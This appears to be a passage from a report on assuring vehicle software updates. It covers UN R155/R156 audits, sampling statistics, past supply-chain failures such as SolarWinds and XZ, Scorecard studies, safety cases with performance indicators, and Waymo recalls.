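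The authority or technical service also has to test a vehicle when it approves a model. Under Regulation 155, it must focus on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high. For updates, testers could send the vehicle a file with one altered byte, try to install an old release with a valid signature, and then cut the power halfway through a genuine update. They could also read the RXSWIN and software versions through the diagnostic port and compare them with the register.

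The auditor records the results as findings, which are judgements on whether the evidence meets a stated requirement. The two UN regulations don't set grades for findings, but auditors of management systems commonly call a finding major if it casts doubt on whether a process works at all, and minor if it is an isolated lapse. They may also record an observation, which is a weakness that doesn't yet break a requirement. One unsigned test report would normally be a minor finding. It would be a major finding if 8 of 59 sampled releases had no assessment of their effect on approvals.

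Writing the eight missing assessments would not fix the cause of the major finding. If the release tool lets engineers skip the assessment, the company should change the tool to block incomplete releases and search the other 241 releases for the same gap. The auditor should close the finding only after seeing that the change works, for example by checking releases made since the change. A new written procedure is weak evidence by itself, because the company may not follow it.

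### What a clean sample shows

Auditors rarely have time to read every release record. If a fraction p of all records is faulty, the probability that n randomly chosen records are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest fault rate consistent with a clean sample at 95 per cent confidence, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Records checked, all clean | Highest fault rate still plausible | Chance of a clean sample if 5% of records are faulty |
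|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost zero |

An auditor who checks 20 records and finds no faults can't rule out a fault rate of about 14 per cent. If one of the 20 is faulty, the highest plausible rate rises to about 22 per cent.

The formula assumes that the company has far more records than the auditor checks. In a smaller collection, a clean sample of the same size sets a somewhat lower limit on the share of records likely to be faulty. If a robot maker has made only 40 releases and the auditor checks 20 and finds no faults, at most 4 of the 40 are likely to be faulty, or 10 per cent. If the auditor finds 59 clean records at the carmaker with 300 releases, at most 13 of the 300 are likely to be faulty.

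The sample also has to be random. If the company chooses which 59 records to show, the calculation doesn't apply, because the company can choose its best ones. Even a random sample can miss a small group of risky releases. Suppose 12 of the 300 releases were emergency fixes, which engineers prepared in a hurry. A random sample of 59 would contain two or three of them on average, but would have a 7 per cent chance of containing none. It makes more sense to check all 12 and randomly sample the rest.

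Many checks don't need sampling. A person has to read an assessment to judge whether it is sensible, but if every connected car reports the hashes of its software, the auditor can use a computer to compare them all with the configuration baseline. Even if all 59 cars in a sample passed, nearly 500 in a fleet of 10,000 could still have the wrong software, and there is little reason to accept that uncertainty when reports from every car are available.

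If a single test vehicle correctly rejects an altered file, other vehicles with the same hardware and software should do so too, because they share the design. The test is therefore good evidence about the design. It is very weak evidence about faults that vary from car to car, such as an interrupted update or a replacement part with old software, because by the formula one good car shows almost nothing about the fleet. Checking documents without testing a vehicle, as EY did in its review of Yutong buses, provides even weaker evidence.

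### Reading the findings

A manufacturer or authority can use several measures to follow findings over time. Suppose two audits of the same company gave these results:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 12 | 7 |
| Major findings | 1 | 2 |
| Findings that repeat an earlier one | 2 | 4 |
| Median age of open findings | 60 days | 210 days |
| Corrections past their agreed date | 1 | 3 |
| Release records examined | 59 | 20 |

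The company's audit findings fell by over 40 per cent, but the auditor examined only about a third as many records in 2026, so findings per record rose from 0.20 to 0.35. The comparison is rough because some findings come from interviews and vehicle tests, but it makes the fall much weaker evidence of improvement.

Repeated findings are probably the most worrying, because they suggest that the company corrected individual cases without removing the cause. The age of open findings is more useful than the average time to close them, because a company can lower that average by quickly correcting easy problems while a difficult one stays open for years. Overdue corrections show whether managers give people the time and money to make the promised corrections.

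A low number of findings may reflect a short audit, a scope that excludes suppliers, or an auditor who lacks the expertise to question an engineer's answer. Published figures should therefore include the scope, the number of records examined and the number of days spent. Without these, a company with 9 findings from a thorough audit could look worse than one with 2 findings from a single afternoon.

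Authorities may also judge the same evidence differently. To limit this, Regulation 155 requires each authority to tell the others which methods and minimum levels of performance it uses, at least 14 days before it first grants an approval based on them. Other authorities can comment, and if they can't agree, a UN working group settles on a common interpretation. The original text of Regulation 156 has no such procedure.

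### What the public can see

The authorities exchange these documents through DETA, a secure UN database. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it holds about 153,300 approvals uploaded by 23 authorities, covering many regulations besides these two. When an authority refuses or withdraws an approval, it must notify the other countries that apply the regulation. Neither regulation requires it to publish the audit report, the findings or the refusal, and authorities must keep manufacturers' technical secrets confidential. Some manufacturers announce receiving a certificate, but this doesn't show how many findings they had to correct first.

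The most visible effect of Regulation 155 so far is that carmakers have withdrawn some older models. In the EU, the regulation began to apply to existing models in July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports cars there but kept selling them elsewhere. Volkswagen dropped the small Up and the Transporter T6.1, and the head of the brand said giving the Up new electronics would have cost too much.

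The companies made these decisions themselves, so they are not examples of failed audits. The decisions show that the rule was expensive to meet for designs that predate it, even though the regulation made some allowance for older models. If a manufacturer could show that it could not have developed a model under a certified management system, it had to show instead that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. The decisions don't show that anyone had hacked these cars or that the cars were unusually easy to hack.

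### Must the same authority issue both documents?

Carmakers often work with several approval authorities, so a company could get its management-system certificate from one country and approval for a particular model from another. In March 2026, Germany reported a case where this had made it hard to assess a manufacturer and enforce the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). Germany proposed that the authority approving a vehicle must also have issued the certificate. By May, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK had joined the proposal, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

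Suppose authority A certifies a carmaker's processes and authority B approves one of its cars. If B discovers that the carmaker ignores reports of vulnerabilities, B can't withdraw A's certificate. Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to send its yearly report to "the Approval Authority" but doesn't specify which one, so B might never see it. The proposal's supporters want to have one authority assess the processes and the vehicle together, and to clarify who receives the yearly reports.

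The manufacturers' associations reply that a management system covers a whole company, so a carmaker with three approval authorities would need three certificates for the same processes. Comments submitted in April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *CSMS and SUMS*, add that the widely used quality and environmental management standards, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, have no such rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) describes the further objection that a successful challenge to one certificate would leave the status of the other two unclear, although all three cover the same system.

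In June, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA proposed an alternative for Regulation 155, set out in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The manufacturer would give the second authority more information about its management system on request, and that authority could refuse approval if the information was insufficient. All the authorities involved would receive the manufacturer's reports.

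This would solve most of the information problem with little extra work. It would only partly solve the enforcement problem, because B could refuse to approve new models but could not withdraw A's certificate. The associations' concern about duplicate work is reasonable, but authorities can reduce that work and still make their own judgements. In August, the UK proposed guidance that would let them cooperate and accept documents from an earlier assessment. A second authority that rereads A's documents and takes its own sample of releases might also find something A missed.

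GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN task force discussed the proposal on 3 September without reaching a consensus. Later that month, its parent working group on automated vehicles adopted an amended version. The World Forum is due to vote on it in March 2027, so the requirement is not yet in force. The associations have also suggested changing the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind these regulations, so that authorities could voluntarily accept each other's certificates. Several countries had already opposed automatic recognition in September 2025.

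### Self-certification in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and a new model can go on sale without government approval. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, tests some vehicles after they reach the market, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. The federal standards have no equivalent of the SUMS certificate, and NHTSA's 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

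The UN approach lets an authority discover a missing process before anyone is harmed. An auditor could ask a company how it prevents engineers from releasing the wrong file, and refuse the certificate if it has no convincing answer. Under the US system, the regulator may first learn of the weakness from a faulty update. But a US manufacturer can send out an urgent fix without waiting for an authority, while a manufacturer under the UN rules may first need to have an approval extended if the update affects it.

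The US system also makes some failures easier to study. Outsiders know how many vehicles Rivian's 2023 mistake affected because NHTSA publishes recall reports. A European buyer can't expect to see a comparable report of what an auditor found at the same company.

It is difficult to tell which approach prevents more faulty updates. Many manufacturers sell in both markets and may use the same update processes everywhere, so US drivers can benefit from a European audit. Comparing recall counts wouldn't answer the question either, because they also depend on how actively each country looks for defects. A better comparison would use the share of updates that a manufacturer had to withdraw or repair in each market, counted the same way in both, and the number of vehicles each update reached.

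## Which past failures would these measures have caught?

The best practical test of these measures is to work out what each would have done in past failures with known causes. A controlled trial would be hard to run, because serious failures are rare and no carmaker would leave half its fleet unprotected for comparison. Two of the five failures below involved Jeeps. The other three affected ordinary computers, but vehicle software also depends on build servers, open-source libraries and package stores like the ones that failed.

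### Five failures

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee over the internet. Its entertainment unit accepted commands from the mobile network without a password. A chip connected to the car's internal network didn't check software signatures, so they could use the entertainment unit to replace the chip's software and then send commands to systems such as the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners USB sticks with corrected software, while the network operator Sprint blocked the connection. Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with the company for nearly nine months.

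SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) dates the break-in to September 2019. When Orion was being compiled, the attackers' malware on the build server added a backdoor to a source file. SolarWinds signed the result, and thousands of organisations installed it in the first half of 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the attack that December, and SolarWinds revoked the signing certificate. How the malware reached the build server is still unknown.

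XZ Utils is a compression tool that many Linux systems include. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing patches. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let the attackers run commands on other people's servers. In March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, noticed that the backdoor slowed down his system and published a warning before the attackers had exploited it. Linux distributions went back to older versions of XZ Utils.

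The npm attack of September 2025, known as Shai-Hulud, spread by itself. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the computer for publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of that developer's own packages. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed them and tightened its publishing rules.

The last failure involved no attacker. In October 2025, Jeep's manufacturer sent some Wrangler 4xe hybrids a genuine update that could interrupt communication between the unit that connects the car to the mobile network and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could then reset on the road and cut the power without warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) covers 24,238 vehicles. The company began receiving reports on 10 October. On 14 October NHTSA phoned to report more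 than 200 complaints, and the company opened its investigation the same day. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

The company stopped the loss of power with a change on its own servers, which WardsAuto describes as a temporary fix. A permanent fix took longer, and on 23 October FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers to stop selling the affected vehicles and included a letter telling owners that no remedy was available yet.

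### What each measure would have done

In this table, "prevent" means the failure would not have reached users or would not have harmed them. "Reveal" means someone would have learned of the problem sooner, and "shorten" means people would have found and repaired the affected systems faster. Each answer assumes people used the measure properly and acted on the result.

| Measure | Jeep Cherokee | SolarWinds | XZ | npm | Jeep 4xe |
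|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update signatures | Prevent the worst part | No | No | No | No |
| Independent rebuilding | No | Prevent | Reveal, if done from the repository | Reveal | No |
| Provenance records | No | Perhaps prevent | Perhaps reveal | Prevent, if users had required them | No |
| SBOM matching | Shorten | Shorten | Shorten | Shorten | No |
| Traceability | Perhaps reveal | No | No | No | Perhaps prevent; did shorten |
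| Audit | Reveal, with a vehicle test | Unknown | No | No | Perhaps reveal |

Signatures would have caught few of these failures because in four of the five cases the harmful software came from someone with valid credentials. In the Cherokee, a signature check on the chip would have kept the attackers away from the brakes, but they could still have tampered with the entertainment unit through the open connection.

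An audit of Fiat Chrysler's documents alone, like EY's review of Yutong buses, would probably have missed that connection. A tester who tried to reach the car through the mobile network would have had a good chance of finding it. An auditor could also have asked why nine months of warnings had not led to a recall.

Rebuilding Orion on a clean machine would have produced a different file from the backdoored one. But Orion's source code was closed, so SolarWinds would have had to run the second build system itself. The attackers had been inside the company for about five months before they began inserting the backdoor, which is long enough to find a second system that uses the same administrator accounts. Whether a rebuild would have prevented the attack therefore depends on the second system having separate staff and passwords.

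Provenance is less certain to have caught the attack, because the malware changed the source only during the build and then restored it. An ordinary attestation would therefore have listed the correct repository and revision. Isolating builds from one another would have helped against malware left by an earlier build, but not against attackers who controlled the build platform.

Whether a rebuild would have exposed the XZ backdoor depends on which source the rebuilder used. The repository contained the backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive. A distribution that rebuilt its package from that archive would have got an exact match. A rebuild from the repository would have differed, but release archives often contain extra generated files, so someone would still have had to notice the malicious script among them.

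A rule that archives must come from an automated build of the repository would have forced Jia Tan to put the script in the repository, where others could read it. This might not have been enough, because Jia Tan had permission to change the repository and, as Hamer and colleagues note, the other maintainer was taking a break from the internet when the backdoor went in.

The npm malware published packages directly with stolen credentials, so the infected versions lacked the attestations that a project's normal build would have produced. Users who refused packages without attestations would have been safe. The same rule would have failed against the TanStack attack eight months later, because those malicious packages had valid attestations. The table cell is therefore correct for the 2025 malware, but it doesn't show that the rule is enough today.

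The recall report for the Jeep 4xe doesn't explain how the fault got into the release. Checks on where the file came from would not have caught the fault if the company meant to send that file. If engineers sent the wrong build, as Rivian's did in 2023, comparing the signing log with the list of approved releases could have stopped it. If they sent the right build with an undiscovered fault, a recorded link between the communication unit and the hybrid processor could have prompted a test of the two together, but that test would have caught the fault only if it reproduced the reset. The company's update records did link the release to vehicles, and the company used them to identify the affected vehicles within two days of opening its investigation.

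### Why five cases are not enough

These answers benefit from hindsight, because the right check is easy to name once the cause is known. The sample is also biased, because attacks blocked by a signature check rarely make the news, so famous failures make signatures look weaker than they are. The five cases also leave out most kinds of attack. Haque and colleagues cite a catalogue of 107 ways to attack a software supply chain, linked to 94 real incidents, and conclude that no single safeguard is enough.

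Hamer and colleagues compared attacks with defenses more systematically. They identified 114 attack techniques in 106 reports on SolarWinds, XZ and Log4j, and matched them to 73 security tasks from ten published frameworks. Log4j is a logging library in which developers had accidentally left a serious flaw. They scored each task by multiplying the number of attacks it would have helped against by the number of techniques it counters.

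Limiting what each user may do scored highest (90), followed by monitoring systems (87) and controlling traffic at the edge of a network (75). None of these measures is specific to software supply chains. A carmaker that keeps excellent provenance records but leaves its build server open should therefore secure the server first.

However, the scoring treats all techniques as equally important, so a task that hinders thirty minor steps scores higher than one that blocks the decisive step. Rebuilding Orion would have scored low, although it could have stopped the attack before any customer installed the backdoor.

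Hamer and colleagues also found three useful tasks that none of the ten frameworks included: supporting open-source projects with money or staff, scanning development and build systems for unusual behaviour, and arranging in advance to work with other organisations during an attack. Even a company that carried out all 73 tasks would have had gaps. The researchers also recommend introducing new versions of components in stages. Staging limited the damage from XZ, because Debian had not yet put the backdoored version into its stable release. It would probably have limited the Jeep 4xe failure too, since the problem would have appeared in the first few hundred vehicles.

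### Whether better scores mean fewer vulnerabilities

If these practices work, projects that follow them should have fewer security problems. Researchers have tested this with OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that scores GitHub projects from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices, such as code review. It also calculates an average that gives more weight to practices that are riskier to neglect.

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, studied 2,422 npm and Python packages. Packages had on average 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities for each extra point in their overall security score, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The relationship was weak, as the score accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in vulnerability counts.

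Good practices are unlikely to create flaws, so something else probably explains the result. Zahan and colleagues suggest that popular packages attract more researchers and attackers, who find more of their flaws. The packages in the study had 72 million downloads on average. Projects with more developers also tend to have more vulnerabilities, and careful projects may find and report more of their own.

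The public vulnerability data were also incomplete. Zahan and colleagues cite a test of OpenMRS, a medical records program, in which researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the public list had 11. If most flaws never become public, a count of public flaws partly measures how hard people have looked for them. Scorecard also judged maintenance and similar habits over the previous 90 days, while the vulnerabilities could be many years old.

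The choice of packages may matter even more. Zahan and colleagues started with 958,547 scored packages but kept only those with at least one reported vulnerability, about 1 in 400. Their study therefore could not show whether good practices prevent a package from having any reported vulnerabilities.

They also tried to predict the number of vulnerabilities from the individual practices. Their best model explained 12 per cent of the variation, and their worst did slightly worse than guessing the average every time. They still recommend code review, active maintenance, protected branches and a published security policy as ways to reduce vulnerabilities. Their evidence doesn't show that these practices do so, because a practice can help predict the number of vulnerabilities without lowering it.

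Summaries of *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) may mislead readers. The paper reports finding fewer vulnerabilities in packages with robust practices. Its 5,916 vulnerabilities affected 2,422 packages, not all 958,547 as it also reports.

*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025), a later and much larger study, did find the expected benefit. It compared 146,951 npm packages, matching projects of similar age, size and popularity. In its detailed analysis, projects with above-average scores had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than similar projects with lower scores.

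The two results can both be true, because Zahan and colleagues counted every vulnerability ever reported in a package, while the later study counted only those still unfixed, including ones inherited from other packages. A well-run project could easily have a long history of reported flaws but few unfixed ones. The unfixed flaws matter more to a carmaker choosing a library.

The later result also has a weakness, because its count of open vulnerabilities came from Scorecard, whose overall score normally includes a check for open vulnerabilities. With the 15 checks and weights that Zahan and colleagues list, this check makes up 7.5 of 95 points of weight, or about 8 per cent. Two projects with identical habits would therefore differ by 0.8 points if one had no open vulnerabilities and the other had ten. That is a large difference when 90 per cent of the projects score 3.6 or less. Unless the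 researchers removed this check from the overall score, part of the benefit they found comes from counting open vulnerabilities in both the score and the outcome.

The evidence on repair times is contradictory. The paper's abstract reports that projects with better practices repaired vulnerable dependencies 216.8 days faster. Its detailed analysis, apparently from an earlier version, found that after matching, projects with better scores took 74.7 days longer. Large, new projects with many contributors were faster, and small, old ones were slower. Because the result reverses when the analysis changes, the data can't yet support a firm claim either way.

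All of these studies covered open-source packages at one point in time, and none followed vehicles. A high score is a fair reason to prefer one library over a similar one, but it is weak evidence of how often a car that uses the library will fail.

### How the measures can mislead

Staff who are rewarded for good figures have a reason to improve them by the easiest route. Attackers can also imitate the signs of a healthy project. Zahan and colleagues describe a 2022 warning from the security company Checkmarx that people can fake the dates and authors of changes on GitHub to make a new project look old and well maintained.

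Jia Tan, the XZ attacker, did real maintenance work on the project, submitting patches for two years. Scorecard's maintenance check gives projects higher scores for recent changes and replies to users, so this work would have tended to raise XZ's score.

Each measure can also stop working without anyone noticing:

| Measure | How it can mislead | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Update signatures | Staff sign whatever the build server delivers | Submit an unapproved file for signing |
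| Independent rebuilding | A rebuilder copies the published hash without building anything | Send rebuilders a file that doesn't match its source |
| Provenance records | The checking program accepts files that have no attestation | Submit a file without one |
| SBOM matching | A supplier omits a library, or the scanner loses access to a database | Add a library with a known flaw to a test build |
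| Traceability | Engineers link a requirement to any test that passed | Have another team check random links |
| Audit | The company tidies the records it expects to show | Choose the records on the day |

Most of the tests in the last column are fault injection, in which someone plants a known fault to see whether the check finds it. This is especially useful for testing outside rebuilders, who protect against a dishonest manufacturer only if they actually rebuild the software. If a rebuilder confirms releases without rebuilding them, its confirmations look the same as an honest rebuilder's until a release arrives that should not match the rebuilt copy.

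Before the SolarWinds attackers inserted their backdoor, they added harmless empty code to builds of the company's Orion software to see whether anyone would notice. SolarWinds could have run the same test and learned that nobody was comparing its builds with its source code.

Planted faults also give a rough estimate of what a check misses. Suppose a carmaker plants 20 faults in its release process over a year, with a separate barrier to keep them out of customers' cars, and its checks catch 17, or 85 per cent. In the same year, the checks catch 34 real faults. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 40 real faults and about 6 got through. Real faults are often harder to catch, so 6 is probably too low. Even if the checks had caught all 20 planted faults, they could plausibly miss up to 14 per cent of such faults, the same limit as for a clean audit sample of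 20.

Random checks work partly by deterrence. Suppose an engineer invents ten test records, and an auditor examines a random tenth of all records closely enough to recognise an invented one. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the engineer knows in advance which records the auditor will examine, that chance is close to zero.

Missing data is harder to notice than false data. Zahan and colleagues point out that four of Scorecard's checks looked for mistakes in a project's automated GitHub workflows and gave full marks to projects that had no such workflows. In the 2025 data, three of these checks had no result for more than 72 per cent of projects. Under the old rule, many of these projects would have received full marks for workflows they didn't have.

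Missing replies can also distort a carmaker's survey of its suppliers. Suppose it asks 50 suppliers whether outsiders can reproduce their builds. Thirty say yes, 5 say no and 15 don't reply. The rate is 86 per cent among those that replied, but could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent among all 50. The carmaker should publish that range and the number of missing replies. It should also follow up with those 15 suppliers first, because a firm with a good answer has little reason to withhold it.

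Alerts can also fail to reach the right people. Google's OSS-Fuzz automatically tests open-source programs and emails the developers when it finds a fault. Hamer and colleagues report that Jia Tan changed the main contact address for XZ to one that Jia Tan controlled. The tests could continue, but the attacker would read the results first. A carmaker should send important alerts to at least two people in different teams and occasionally trigger a false alert to see who responds.

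### When several measures share a source

A flaw in a shared compiler can make every rebuilder's result wrong. Similarly, an error in shared records can undermine a manufacturer's signatures, SBOMs and audit all at once.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a car has the wrong software. A check always passes if the software is right, but it also passes 20 per cent of the time if the software is wrong. After one pass, the chance of wrong software falls to 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or 2.2 per cent. After three independent checks pass, it falls to 0.09 per cent. But if all three checks read the same database, the second and third will pass whenever the first does, so the chance stays at 2.2 per cent however many such checks the manufacturer adds.

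If the compromised SolarWinds build server had also produced a provenance attestation and an SBOM, both would have been consistent with the signature, even though the signed program contained a backdoor. Only a rebuild on a separate machine would have provided independent evidence.

Hamer and colleagues used four methods to decide which tasks counter which attack techniques, and kept only the pairs that at least three methods supported. One method followed published links between frameworks, and another asked a language model. The model may well have learned from those same links, in which case its agreement with the first method would be weaker evidence that a pair is correct.

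The shared source can also be the software used to design the car's chips, which secure boot and remote attestation both rely on. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, examined how attackers could alter a chip by tampering with these design tools. They identified 717 possible attacks, rated 60 as highly feasible and carried out three on open-source tools. Existing security guidance left gaps, particularly for unchecked open-source components and files passed between tools. If the program that produces a circuit and the program that verifies it use the same altered library, verification could pass a circuit that differs from the intended design.

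A manufacturer can test whether its checks rely on the same source by changing the approved hash of one file in a copy of its release database and running all the checks against the copy. Checks that use other records should report a conflict. Those that accept the changed hash all depend on the database, so the manufacturer should count them as one piece of evidence in the safety case.

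## How does the evidence enter decisions to release, restrict or recall?

A manufacturer can base its decisions about whether to release an update, and what to do with its vehicles when a check fails, on its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. If the manufacturer writes the argument in advance, its engineers can see immediately which claim a bad result affects.

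### A safety argument for the installed software

Suppose a company that runs 2,000 robotaxis claims that every car carrying passengers today started with software the company had approved for that car. The company deliberately limits the claim, which doesn't cover parked cars or changes to a car's working memory after it starts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
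| 1. Reviewers approved the source code that went into the build | Signed review log and the revision named in the provenance attestation | The build used a revision that nobody approved |
| 2. The approved build steps turned that source into this program | The attestation and a matching rebuild on a separately run system | The rebuild differs and nobody can explain why |
| 3. The company signed this file on purpose | Signing log and a separately kept list of approved releases | The log has a signature with no matching approval |
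| 4. Each car installed the complete release meant for it | Version reports from every ECU, compared with the configuration baseline | One car has ECUs on two different releases |
| 5. Each car started with those files and settings | Remote attestation that morning | A car reports an unknown hash or doesn't answer |
| 6. The records behind these sub-claims don't all come from one source | A trial with one altered hash in a copy of the release database | Every check accepts the altered hash |

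Engineers call the findings in the last column defeaters. Some show that a sub-claim is false, as an unknown hash does for sub-claim 5, while others show only that the evidence no longer supports it. If a thief copies the signing key, every file in the fleet may still be genuine, but the company can't tell its own signatures from the thief's. Either kind of defeater is a reason to keep a car off the road, but a false sub-claim calls for new software, while an unsupported one calls for new keys and fresh evidence.

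The main claim holds only if the first five sub-claims are all true. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 per cent, whether or not they are independent. The weakest sub-claim matters most. With four sub-claims at 0.1 per cent and one at 5 per cent, the limit is 5.4 per cent. Halving the 5 per cent risk lowers the limit to 2.9 per cent, while removing one of the 0.1 per cent risks lowers it only to 5.3 per cent.

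The integrity argument is one branch of the full safety case. Another branch has to show that the approved software drives safely. Most of the evidence for that branch comes from simulations and a few test cars, so it applies only to cars that the integrity argument shows are running that software.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. One of its principal contributors explains in the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the standard doesn't require any particular technology or design, but does require an independent assessor, who mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor may work for the company being assessed, so a claim to follow UL 4600 doesn't by itself mean that an outsider has checked the safety case.

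A safety case that is sound at release can be wrong a month later. UL 4600 deals with this through safety performance indicators, measured values with thresholds that test whether a claim still holds. Unlike ordinary statistics, such as the average age of open vulnerabilities, each indicator is tied to a claim. For example, a safety case might claim that the company repairs every flaw affecting the brakes by its deadline. One overdue flaw makes that claim false, and the company then has to repair the cars, restrict them, or show that a weaker claim is still enough.

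Leading indicators measure warning signs, such as near misses, while lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on two leading indicators to the UN working group on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of ordinary drivers, to test how well the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision separated crashes from normal driving. Distance scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

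These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that either measure would flag far more harmless moments than dangerous ones. The drivers were human, and a robotaxi may keep different distances. The results better support using such measures to compare months or software releases than to predict a particular crash.

Software records can also supply leading indicators, because a failed rebuild or an overdue patch can show up before anyone is hurt.

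### Four indicators, with owners and actions

The thresholds in this table are illustrative and would suit a robotaxi fleet.

| Indicator | Owner | Threshold | Action if crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild match: share of driving and braking files that a second build system reproduces exactly | Head of build security | 100% | Hold the release; if it is already on the road, roll back to the last version that matched |
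| Overdue exploitable vulnerabilities: flaws that an attacker can reach, that could affect driving and that are past their repair date | Head of product security | None | Keep cars out of the conditions where the flaw is dangerous; stop the fleet if attackers are using it |
| Untraced safety requirements: those without a hazard, a software item or an up-to-date test result | Head of safety engineering | None for steering, braking or detecting people; 1% for the rest | Hold the release; if it is already on the road, allow only the conditions that the tests cover |
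| Overdue audit findings: major findings past their agreed correction date | Head of quality | None more than 30 days late | Hold releases that depend on the faulty process, apart from urgent security fixes |

Each owner needs the authority to act without asking the release manager, who is under pressure to keep the schedule. Someone else should set the thresholds well before the release, since otherwise people may be tempted to adjust them to fit the results. The company should also treat missing data as a crossed threshold, because a rebuild that never ran supports the claim no better than one that failed.

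Averaging the four results into one score would be a mistake, because a perfect rebuild would then offset an unfixed flaw in the brakes.

Strict thresholds will sometimes hold up a harmless release, for example when 61 of 62 files match and the last one differs only in a timestamp. The owner could grant a written exception, as Debian's release managers do for some packages. The exception should apply to one hash and expire with that release, and an engineer should fix the build before the next release.

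The four actions have different drawbacks. Holding a release leaves cars running the old software, including any faults the new version would have fixed. Limiting where or when cars drive helps only if the danger depends on the place or the conditions. A missing night-time test is a good reason to allow only daytime driving, but an unexplained difference in a program could affect the car in any conditions. Rolling back requires an older version that is still acceptable and that the car's chips will still start.

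Stopping the fleet can be dangerous too, because 2,000 cars that halt at once may block ambulances. In most cases the company should let the cars finish their trips and return to the depot, and order an immediate stop only if a few more minutes of driving would be more dangerous than stopping. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has proposed that the UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

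### An urgent patch that hasn't finished its safety tests

The security team and the safety team can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose someone publishes a way to freeze robotaxis' pedestrian detectors through the vehicles' mobile connections. Developers have a patch the same day, but the full set of driving tests takes ten days. Security engineers put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent a day, while safety engineers see a 3 per cent chance that the patch contains a dangerous fault.

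| Option | Chance of an attack or a dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| Keep driving without the patch until the tests finish | 9.6% |
| Install the patch on every car now | 3% |
| Block the vulnerable connection, finish the tests, then install | 0.5% |
| Park every car until the tests finish | Close to zero |

The first figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰. The third assumes that the block cuts the daily chance of an attack to 0.05 per cent. The table also assumes that the patch closes the flaw, that the full tests would find any dangerous fault, and that an attack and a faulty patch would do equal harm.

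The estimates are guesses, but choosing between the first two options doesn't require precise ones. Waiting without protection is better than installing the patch at once only if the daily chance of an attack is below about 0.3 per cent. Once attackers have published instructions, few engineers could defend an estimate that low.

If the cars can drive safely without the connection, blocking it is the best way to keep them in service. If they can't, the company should park them while it runs the most relevant tests, which trace links help to identify. For example, if the patch changes one library and the links connect that library to 14 of the 400 safety requirements, engineers can run the tests for those 14 first, perhaps in a day. They still have to run the other tests afterwards, because some links will be missing or wrong.

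The company can then install the patch on 20 cars without passengers, then on 200, and then on the rest. A fault that appears in the first group affects 1 per cent of the fleet. The safety case should record a temporary claim with an end date, for example that the patched cars are acceptably safe at up to 50 km/h until the tenth day. The cars stop operating if the tests haven't finished by then.

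A company that sells cars to private owners has less control, because it can't call the cars back to a depot and some owners won't install the patch for weeks. But it may be able to switch off the automated driving function remotely and leave the car usable by a human driver. Parking a vehicle carries almost no risk if nobody needs it, but a stranded owner may take a more dangerous form of transport.

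### Waymo's recalls

All four indicators can be within their thresholds while the cars drive dangerously. In May 2025 Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, recalled 1,212 cars because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had counted 16 such collisions from 2022 to 2024, none of which injured anyone. The cars ran Waymo's own software, so a perfect integrity check would have passed them all.

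In the US, a recall is a formal notice that vehicles have a safety defect, together with a promise to repair it. If a software update can fix the defect, the vehicles don't have to go to a workshop. Waymo had finished installing the corrected software by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall, so the notice publicly recorded a repair that was already in use.

Waymo filed another recall in December 2025, for 3,067 cars whose software could make them drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. It had already updated the fleet in November. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had made software changes meant to fix the problem. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

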